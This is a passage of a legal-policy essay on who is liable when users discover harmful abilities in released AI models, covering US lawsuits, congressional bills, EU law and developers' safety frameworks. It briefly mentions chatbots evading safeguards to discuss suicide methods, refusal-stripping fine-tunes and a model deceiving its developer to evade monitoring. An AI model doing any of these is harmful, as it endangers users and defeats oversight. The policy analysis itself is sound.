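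This proposal is sensible, but it goes beyond *DeVries*. The Court was applying maritime law, and it rejected a rule based on foreseeability alone. It limited the duty to equipment that requires the dangerous part, and image generators don't require anyone to fine-tune them on abusive pictures.

Many states also recognise a duty to warn about dangers that a seller discovers, or should have discovered, after the sale. Under the Restatement, the danger must be substantial enough to justify the burden of warning, and the seller must be able to identify and reach people who don't already know of it. Halden could reach Postern in minutes, but if it had released the weights openly, it might have no way to identify or contact the model's users.

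### Whether a model is a product

Whether product liability covers AI models is unsettled. Courts traditionally applied it to physical goods, not to services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of the book as a product, though it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products.

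Sharkey thinks courts should stop relying on whether a thing is physical and ask whether it exposes society to grave, widespread harm. This fits the purpose of product liability, but a court might see no widespread danger in a letting assistant that helps one man find one woman, unless it also considers everyone else who could use the same trick.

Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, took a narrower approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI. In May 2025 Conway let most of the lawsuit go ahead, including the negligence claim. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's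 output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component supplier.

The decision suggests that the former tenant would do better to argue that the assistant had no safeguard against tracing private individuals than to argue that the address it produced was defective information. The component claim might also help her hold Halden liable as well as Postern. But a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Judge Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could test those allegations.

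### The user who breaks the rules

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him after suggesting it could talk about the subject if he was writing a story. Their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and blamed what it called Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. It noted that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards or using the service for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

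The repeated referrals are relevant evidence about how well the safeguards worked. The terms are a weaker defence, because forbidding a use shows that the company foresaw it, and the defence of misuse is strongest when the misuse was unforeseeable. A jury might still reduce an award because a user knowingly broke the rules, though that seems a harsh argument to make about a child in crisis. The argument would not work against the former tenant, who never agreed to any terms or broke them.

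*Garcia* and *Raine* concern conversation and self-harm rather than a newly discovered capability, since chatbots were already widely known to be able to hold intimate conversations. The cases can indicate how courts will treat software, safeguards and terms of use, but they don't establish what a developer should have done about a capability nobody had tested.

More rulings will probably follow. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints by eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026.

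### Three proposals for the courts

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for claims about general-purpose models, but would add a rule similar to the existing "malfunction" rule in product liability. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, the injured person should be able to reach a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. This rule would help someone whose records an agent had stolen without being told to, because the victim can't see how the developer trained the agent.

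Gabriel Weil would go further and hold developers strictly liable. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*, he argues that developing and deploying advanced AI is abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite. He would also let courts award punitive damages without malice or recklessness. A disaster could be so large that the developer could never pay for it, or that no court would be left to make it pay. Weil would therefore use punitive damages in smaller cases to charge developers for that risk, when an accident shows that they had been taking it.

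Sharkey prefers product liability, combined with close review before release. She argues that lawsuits reveal information about risks and push companies to keep testing, as they have with drugs.

The proposals would treat a user's deliberate misuse differently. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule may not help the former tenant much. A human assistant who looks up an address for his employer, without knowing why, commits no obvious crime, so the model's conduct might not trigger the rule. If it didn't, she would have to prove carelessness in the ordinary way. Weil's strict liability would remove that burden, but a court would still have to decide whether crimes by users are among the risks that make AI abnormally dangerous. If they are, Halden would have to pay even if it had tested as well as anyone could. Under Sharkey's approach, much would depend on whether Halden knew or should have known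 what users were doing.

Strict liability and negligence also lead to different results when a release has benefits the developer can't collect. Suppose that releasing a model would bring other people $100 million in benefits and cause $20 million in harm through misuse that no reasonable precaution could prevent. If the developer expects to earn only $5 million, it has good reason not to release the model under strict liability, although the public would be better off with it. Under negligence, the developer could go ahead. Ramakrishnan regards this sensitivity to outside benefits as a major advantage of negligence.

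A commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, answers that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That is fair, but it doesn't address the case of a developer who earns only $5 million from a model that produces $100 million in benefits. A better answer is that the state could subsidise such models directly, so that the people they injure don't have to, though it might not do so in practice. Sharkey's risk-benefit test counts a design's advantages, but Ramakrishnan objects that product liability focuses too much on consumers' interests, and AI also benefits and harms people who aren't its consumers.

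Open-weight release sharpens this disagreement, because a developer that gives a model away collects even less of its value and can't stop misuse afterwards. Strict liability could end free releases by any company with money to lose. Its supporters might accept that for a model that helps people make weapons, but it would be a large loss for a model whose worst likely use is a nuisance. Product liability may not apply to weights that nobody sold, and Ramakrishnan counts open release among the gaps in its scope. Negligence does apply, and liability depends on whether the developer acted reasonably in releasing the model, given its safeguards and the tests done beforehand.

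For most abilities that users discover, negligence seems the best starting point, since it can distinguish a developer that ignored an obvious danger from one that didn't foresee that its model could help with piano repair. Its weakness is that the injured person must prove the developer was careless. The case for strict liability is much stronger when the possible harm is enormous, because a developer that misjudges the risk may cause losses it could never repay.

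The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted two model state laws that make a similar distinction. One imposes strict liability for catastrophic harm, with no need to prove negligence or a defect (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The other treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model "substantially and unforeseeably" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). People routinely fine-tune open-weight models to remove their refusals, so a developer could have trouble arguing that such a change was unforeseeable.

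### Bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would establish that AI systems are products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law. In the copy of the bill on congress.wiki, a "developer" includes anyone who designs or substantially modifies a system. Postern would therefore probably count as a developer, and so would someone who heavily fine-tuned Halden's model. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

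The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, emphasised civil penalties and said that states could adopt stronger protections.

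Whether this liability rule covers a discovered ability depends largely on the word "unintended." The rule would presumably cover an agent that hacks a database when nobody asked it to. But the letting assistant did exactly what the clerk intended, so the former tenant could rely on the rule only if the final text defines "unintended" by the developer's intentions instead of the user's.

Other proposals also focus on agents. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Targeted News Service lists the act as a discussion draft released on 7 October 2026. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. It would create civil and criminal liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham,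 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as making companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, so a developer that had never evaluated an ability could often avoid liability under that standard even when it had failed the ordinary test of reasonable care. At the same hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

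Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they publish information about their models. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, doctors and lawyers would remain liable for how they use AI, and the protection wouldn't cover non-professional use. The bill therefore follows the logic of the learned intermediary rule, and would not protect a developer whose chatbot advised a patient directly.

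## European rules on who counts as the provider and who pays

The European Union has already passed two laws on questions that Congress is still debating. The AI Act sets safety requirements for AI systems and models, and regulators can fine companies that don't comply. The new Product Liability Directive lets people injured by defective software claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. A company can have duties under both laws, but they identify the responsible company differently.

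Suppose Larkfield, a staffing firm in Vienna, pays for access to Halden's general-purpose chatbot. An employee discovers that the chatbot can rank job candidates about as well as an experienced recruiter when given a two-page prompt and software that feeds in applications one at a time. Larkfield turns this into a screening service and sells it to employers. Halden advertises its chatbot for writing and research, and never tested it for recruitment.

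### How a new purpose makes a new provider

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system or model and supplies it under its own name. Its strictest rules for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, mainly because they are used in sensitive fields such as education, employment and law enforcement. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) gives the example of a system that evaluates job candidates. A chatbot for writing and research isn't high-risk.

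The provider can change after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, another company takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. Roughly, this means a change that the first provider didn't plan for and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
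- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Larkfield has done the last of these. It has not trained a model and has written only a prompt and some ordinary software, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. Halden is no longer the provider of that system, although it is still responsible for the model inside it.

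Under drug law, J.H.'s doctors didn't become the manufacturer of the asthma drug terbutaline when they prescribed it to delay labour. The duties to update the label and review reports of harm stayed with the companies. Under a rule like Article 25, an obstetrician might have had to show that terbutaline was safe for early labour before prescribing it, which no doctor could do for one patient. Larkfield is much better placed to test its screener, because it will use it on thousands of people and can first try it on old applications whose outcomes it knows. It also chose the new purpose, so it seems fair to make it do that testing.

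But Article 25 doesn't cover most of the discoveries that users make. The listed high-risk uses don't include finding a woman's address, as the letting clerk did with an assistant, or looking for flaws in the Linux kernel.

Larkfield will need Halden's help to meet its new duties. The amended article requires the first provider to hand over enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But it lifts this obligation if the first provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Halden's lawyers will presumably want to include this in the terms of use. That is reasonable if Halden really means to keep its chatbot out of recruitment, but a company could also forbid the use in its terms and keep collecting the subscription fees.

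Larkfield would still get some help under the Act, which separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies the model. Developers of general-purpose models must also give documentation to the firms that build on them, with an exception for some open-source models.

### How much retraining makes a new model

Halden remains the provider of its model unless somebody else changes the model enough to become the provider of a new version. The Act doesn't specify how much change is enough, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) requires a significant effect on the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. As a rough guide, whoever modifies the model becomes the provider if the modification uses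 more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

For a typical large language model, the guidelines estimate training computing as:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If Halden trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, C is about 6.3 × 10^24. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24.

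Suppose Larkfield now fine-tunes the model on 50,000 old applications of 2,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in all. This takes about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. At the speed assumed for a modern AI chip in one of the guidelines' examples, a single chip would finish this training in about a day but would take about 135 years to reach the threshold. To reach it, Larkfield would need to train on 5 trillion tokens, a third of what Halden used.

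The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently cross this line. It defends compute as a measure that is imperfect but easy for companies to check, and reasons that anyone who does this much extra training has probably changed the model significantly. But very little training can also change a model significantly, as with Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models or when people remove the refusals from open-weight models. Nobody who did so little training would become the provider under the one-third guide.

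If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing was used to train a model with systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations. If the original developer had used 5 × 10^26 operations and kept the figure secret, modifiers would face a threshold 50 times lower than if it had published the figure.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a computing threshold with a check on whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. This would deal much better than a threshold alone with someone who removes a model's refusals. It would be harder for a small firm to apply, because the firm would have to investigate the risk to find out whether it was required to investigate.

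### Prompts and scaffolds

A company that builds a scaffold for someone else's model will almost certainly not become the model's provider. Prompts and scaffolds use no training compute, so they can never cross the one-third threshold. The broader test is whether the model's capabilities have changed significantly. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect a model's score, but it leaves the model itself unchanged, and the guidelines treat a company that builds a model into a system as the provider of the system only. The Court of Justice, which has the final word on the Act, could interpret it differently.

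That leaves Halden responsible for the model, but how much Halden must do depends on the model's class. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its systemic risks continuously, including after release. The European Commission justifies moving duties to whoever heavily modifies a model by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of such large changes. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes, and it would be strange to exclude prompts and scaffolds, since the developer sells access to the model for those uses.

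Halden's model, at 6.3 × 10^24 operations, falls below the threshold for systemic risk, so Halden mostly has to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If somebody builds a scaffold that makes the model good at tracing people, the rules for general-purpose models don't require anyone to look for that ability. The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, including after an alert from its scientific panel, but somebody has to notice the danger first. The threshold also excludes the computing used to run the model, so a larger token budget may bring out abilities that nobody saw in testing without changing the model's legal class.

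### The Code of Practice

The 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, comes close to describing the elicitation gap. Signatories agree to test these models with state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and extra computing. The elicitation should at least match what relevant misusers could realistically do and the set-ups in which signatories expect people to use the model.

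After release, signatories must update their report on a model if they have reason to believe that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. New tools, more computing power or a new way of building the model into systems could give them such a reason. The Code is better than the one-third guide here because it considers what people can do with the model rather than how much computing power they used to train it.

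The Code also requires signatories to decide who is responsible for risk internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four jobs they must assign: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A named owner with enough staff might have acted sooner on the report of the letting clerk's trick.

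The Commission will concentrate on whether companies that sign the Code keep to it, and may reduce their fines if they do. Developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act, and can expect more requests for information. But even full adherence to the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act. Only official technical standards can do that, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline last updated in October 2026.

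### What applies in December 2026

On 29 May 2026 the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards that companies need in order to follow them weren't ready. On 5 December 2026 the position was as follows:

| Rules | Position |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
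| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| High-risk systems in listed fields, including recruitment | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products first supplied after 9 December 2026 |

Larkfield can therefore sell its screener for almost another year before it must meet the provider's duties. It can use that time to prepare, though much of the detail of the rules is missing. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June report from a Brussels research centre, noted that the Commission was still drafting its guidelines on substantial modification and on how duties are divided between companies. By October only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

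Halden's duties as a model developer already apply. If it breaks them, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of that money goes to anyone the model has harmed.

### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) governs compensation. It treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. Information isn't a product under the Directive, so a publisher isn't liable under it for bad advice in an e-book. Courts will have to decide how the Directive applies to a chatbot, which is software that produces information.

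A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use the product, including some kinds of misuse, and the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. A manufacturer can't make a dangerous product safe just by listing its dangers. A company that designs a product to be capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

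A capability that a user discovers isn't necessarily a new feature. Halden adds a feature if it gives its model web access six months after release, but a user who merely writes a better prompt is using an ability the model already had. This doesn't help Halden much, because if failing to guard against that ability is a defect, the defect was also there at release.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The Directive removes this defence if the defect lies in software that the manufacturer still controls, or in the lack of an update needed for safety. Control includes the ability to supply updates. Halden therefore remains answerable for its hosted model as long as the company runs it. The Directive protects a manufacturer whose customer fails to install an update. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish new weights,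 so it is less clear whether it still controls the old ones.

Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no other threshold for a substantial change, the change must both alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and create a new danger, change an existing one or increase the risk. This definition doesn't mention training, so adding a scaffold to a model could qualify.

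Hacker and Holweg want the two laws to match, so that whoever becomes the new provider of a model also becomes its new manufacturer. That would be simpler for companies, but the Commission's guidelines expressly don't apply to liability law. Keeping the tests separate seems better, because a regulator needs a rule that thousands of firms can check in advance, while a court judging one injury can examine what the modification did.

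One part of the definition could discourage companies from trying to predict modifications. If Halden predicted a modification in its risk assessment, the modification isn't substantial, and whoever makes it doesn't become a manufacturer. If Halden was less careful and failed to predict it, the modifier might have to share the cost of compensation.

### What an injured person has to prove

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity still makes the defect or its link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, the court will presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

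These rules would help the former tenant considerably. Any medically recognised psychological injury from the stalking would count as damage. If a court found both Halden's model and Postern's assistant defective, she could claim the full amount from either company, and the clerk's crime wouldn't reduce what they owed. In the California example, by contrast, she never received most of her award. No contract can limit a company's liability to her, so neither company could rely on its terms of use.

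She would still have to show that an assistant without a safeguard against stalkers is defective. The Directive's preamble gives her some support, with an example in which the manufacturer stays liable when a criminal exploits a security flaw. But the passage on when courts should presume a defect after an obvious malfunction limits unintended foreseeable uses to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and stalking is not lawful. A court could reasonably find the assistant defective or not.

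### Defects that nobody could have found

Under the development risk defence, a company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. The defence seems well suited to capabilities discovered after release.

The defence will probably fail in most such cases. If a user found the ability with ordinary prompts a month after release, the developer could have found it too. Under American negligence law, Halden could argue that a reasonable developer would have stopped testing before a rare success turned up. Under the Directive, the defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable, and a few thousand more attempts would often have revealed it. Halden would have a stronger defence if the ability depended on a technique that nobody had invented yet. Even then, under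 the preamble, discoverability is judged over the whole period in which the manufacturer controlled the product. For a hosted model, the defence would therefore weaken once someone published the technique.

Countries can also remove the defence for particular types of product if they can justify it in the public interest. A government could do this for AI systems, which would leave developers liable even for abilities that no test could have revealed.

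### Free software

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model and shares it for free would normally not be liable. If Larkfield builds that model into its screener, Larkfield, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects.

The Directive can still apply to a company that charges nothing. It applies if the supplier asks for personal data in return and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers for its paid services, but an injured person would have a good argument that it doesn't, because the purpose is commercial.

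The AI Act exempts developers of many open-source models from documentation duties. Developers of models with systemic risk are not exempt, even if they make no money from the models.

### Late national laws

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so two people hurt in the same way could have different rights if one was hurt by a model released in November 2026 and the other by a model released in January 2027. A substantial modification resets the release date for this purpose, even if it arrives as a software update.

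A directive also needs national legislation, which is due the same day. Austria will apparently miss that deadline. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that consultation on the Austrian draft closed on 12 November and that the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. Until Austria passes the legislation, people injured there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. They have to rely on existing law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

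### The rejected applicant

Suppose Larkfield's screener marks down people with career gaps and so rejects many women who have taken time off to raise children. One of them loses a job she would otherwise have got.

From December 2027, the AI Act will make Larkfield answerable to regulators for the screener, but it gives the applicant no right to damages. The Directive won't help her either, even once Austria has implemented it, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. She can't claim under it for discrimination or purely financial loss alone.

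If the rejection led to a medically recognised depression, the Directive would cover her injury. She would still have to persuade a court that an unfair ranking makes a product unsafe, which isn't what people usually mean by unsafe. The court would presume the product defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, but a rule against biased hiring may not be meant to prevent depression.

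If she got that far, Larkfield would be liable as the manufacturer of the screener. Halden would be liable too if its model was defective and made the screener defective, unless it could prove that the fault came from Larkfield's design. Halden has a good defence if Larkfield's prompt included an instruction to prefer unbroken careers, but not if the model did this without one.

Hacker and Holweg suggest that the developer keep a copy of the original model and run it under standard test conditions. If the problem doesn't appear, it is reasonable to blame the customisation. This would work well for an error that came from Larkfield's fine-tuning data. It is much less fair for a hidden ability or bias. Standard tests often fail to reveal those, so the firm that brought one out would be blamed for something the developer had missed. The developer should also have to run the original model with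 the customer's prompt and tools.

The applicant must claim for the discrimination itself under equality or data protection law, which the Directive does not change. The most obvious defendant is the employer that rejected her. To sue Larkfield or Halden, she might have to prove fault under national law, without the benefit of the Directive's rules on evidence.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims. Kierans and colleagues point out that its definition of a duty of care covered fundamental rights as well as life, health and property. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025.

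Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the Parliament were split in October over whether to bring back liability rules. One Green member compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. The new Directive already covers the charger and would cover an AI system that injured someone in the same way, but it doesn't cover the applicant who lost a job.

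## Duties to monitor, retest, warn and withdraw after release

Halden had three weeks to act between the forum reader's report and the stalking. A lawsuit could only compensate the former tenant afterwards. To protect her, somebody at Halden had to read the report, check the claim and block the trick.

### From the report to the fix

A company can't act on a newly discovered capability until it knows about it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, lists the ways it may learn of a safety incident. They include automated monitoring, employees, users' complaints, regulators and the press. Without monitoring, the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on what people tell it or publish.

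Halden then has to check whether the report is true. This costs much less than finding the ability in the first place, because the reader has supplied the method. Suppose the trick works one time in ten. Halden could ask volunteers for a few old emails and permission to look for their addresses, and 29 attempts would give it a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^29). These would cost about $290 at $10 a run, which is roughly the average for the AI Security Institute's hacking tests. Halden could also search its logs to see who else had used the trick. If it had released the weights openly, any researcher with a copy could check the report, but nobody could find out who else had used the trick.

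If the trick works, Halden should test for related ones. Photographs or a delivery receipt might reveal an address just as well as old emails do, and another firm's scaffold might work better than Postern's for finding one.

Halden should warn Postern and its other customers before those results come in, because they can change their own scaffolds immediately. It can tell them privately what to block. If the model were open-weight, Halden would have to publish the warning, and stalkers could read it too.

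Halden can then block searches for private addresses, suspend accounts, turn off web access or withdraw the model. Withdrawal would break every product built on the model, which seems excessive if a filter stops the trick. But if the model turned out to help people make biological weapons, Halden should cut off access before investigating. It should also tell the police if somebody is in danger, and the regulator if the law requires it.

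| Step | Who can do it with a hosted model | Who can do it with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the ability | The developer, from logs and reports, and firms that build on the model | Whoever comes across it |
| Verify it | The developer, and outsiders with an account | Anyone with a copy |
| Test further | The developer, and downstream firms for their own products | Anyone with a copy, including on fine-tuned versions |
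| Warn | The developer, privately or publicly | The developer or anyone else, but only publicly |
| Restrict use | The developer for everybody, and downstream firms for their own products | Each operator for its own copy |
| Withdraw | The developer | Nobody, though websites can stop offering downloads |
| Report to authorities | The developer, downstream firms and the public | The same people, usually with less information |

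OpenAI took several of these steps in 2026 with a model it had trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This was an easy case, because the company controlled all access and had no outside customers to cut off. It also differs from a user's discovery of a new ability, because the failures were unwanted actions by the model.

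### When companies retest a released model

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level. These frameworks cover only extreme harm, so they don't cover a model's ability to find one woman's address. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

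Suppose instead that a user shows that a model released a year ago can, with a new scaffold, help a science graduate make a known biological weapon. The model had failed at this in its developer's tests. All the leading frameworks cover this danger, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), but they differ on what makes the company look at a released model again:

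| Framework | Trigger | Does the user's discovery oblige the company to test again? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A report every three to six months, or sooner if it releases a "significantly more capable" model | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" | Not by itself |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Reason to believe "a model's risk profile may have materially changed" | No, except perhaps for models under EU law |
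| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A later version with "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" | No |

Anthropic relies mainly on regularly scheduled Risk Reports, which cover every model it has released to the public. Between reports, it promises a separate analysis only when it releases a much more capable model or finds that a model in internal use poses much greater risks. Each report's information may be up to 30 days old at publication, so a discovery made just after the cutoff might not appear in a report for about seven months. Anthropic could act sooner, but its policy leaves that to the company's judgment.

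A fixed schedule also creates pressure to rush. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. It extended the interval to six months so that its staff could do the work properly. That was reasonable for routine testing, but a longer interval makes it more important for a company to have a way to respond to discoveries between tests.

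OpenAI's 2025 trigger covers changes that OpenAI itself makes, such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model, but not a user's new scaffold. The company does promise to watch for better elicitation techniques and "reassess our evaluations as needed". Its newer framework fits the biological example better, since the user's demonstration is an obvious reason to think the risk has changed. But the framework provides only that OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests in response.

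OpenAI makes a firmer commitment for models under the EU's AI Act, where it follows the Code of Practice. After a discovery, it will carry out a risk assessment and then update its report on the model, but only if it decides that the discovery undermines its case for accepting the model's risks. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it can skip an update if it plans to release a better model within a month, even though some customers will presumably keep using the old one.

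Both OpenAI documents treat the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may get from a model. OpenAI therefore expects users to find more than its tests did, so it is odd that neither document requires a new test when they do. The company is clearer about jailbreaks. If it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working, it promises to check the evidence and review the safeguards.

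Google DeepMind ties new assessments to new versions of a model, so a user's new scaffold doesn't trigger one. The company says it "may" revise its risk assessments and safeguards based on information gathered after release. It tries to anticipate discoveries by testing with the scaffolds and extra computing that other people are likely to use, and by setting alerts to go off before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. A large enough safety margin would cover many discoveries, but nobody knows how large it has to be. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

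This discretion matters because a bad result can be expensive. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because the old one gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had become dangerous, since doing so would have triggered costly protections or even a pause. Any developer has the same incentive not to retest a model that is already earning money.

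A company could instead promise to run a full set of tests within, say, two weeks of confirming that a released model can do something its framework classifies as dangerous. It would receive many false claims, as Sean Heelan did when o3 gave him dozens of useless reports for each good one. But it would have to run the full tests only on claims its staff had reproduced, and reproducing a claim usually takes little effort.

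### What three states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The laws are similar because New York's lawmakers replaced much of their bill's text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Illinois then used both as models.

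*California SB 53* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a "frontier" model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Halden's model was trained with 6.3 × 10^24, about one-sixteenth of that threshold. Some of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
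| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Must a developer report a dangerous ability that has harmed nobody? | Generally no | Generally no | Probably not |

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Under New York's amended RAISE Act, the 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). A company therefore can't gain time by putting off a formal decision. In Illinois, reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

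The answer in the last row depends on what counts as a critical safety incident. California and New York use the same four categories:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
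- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

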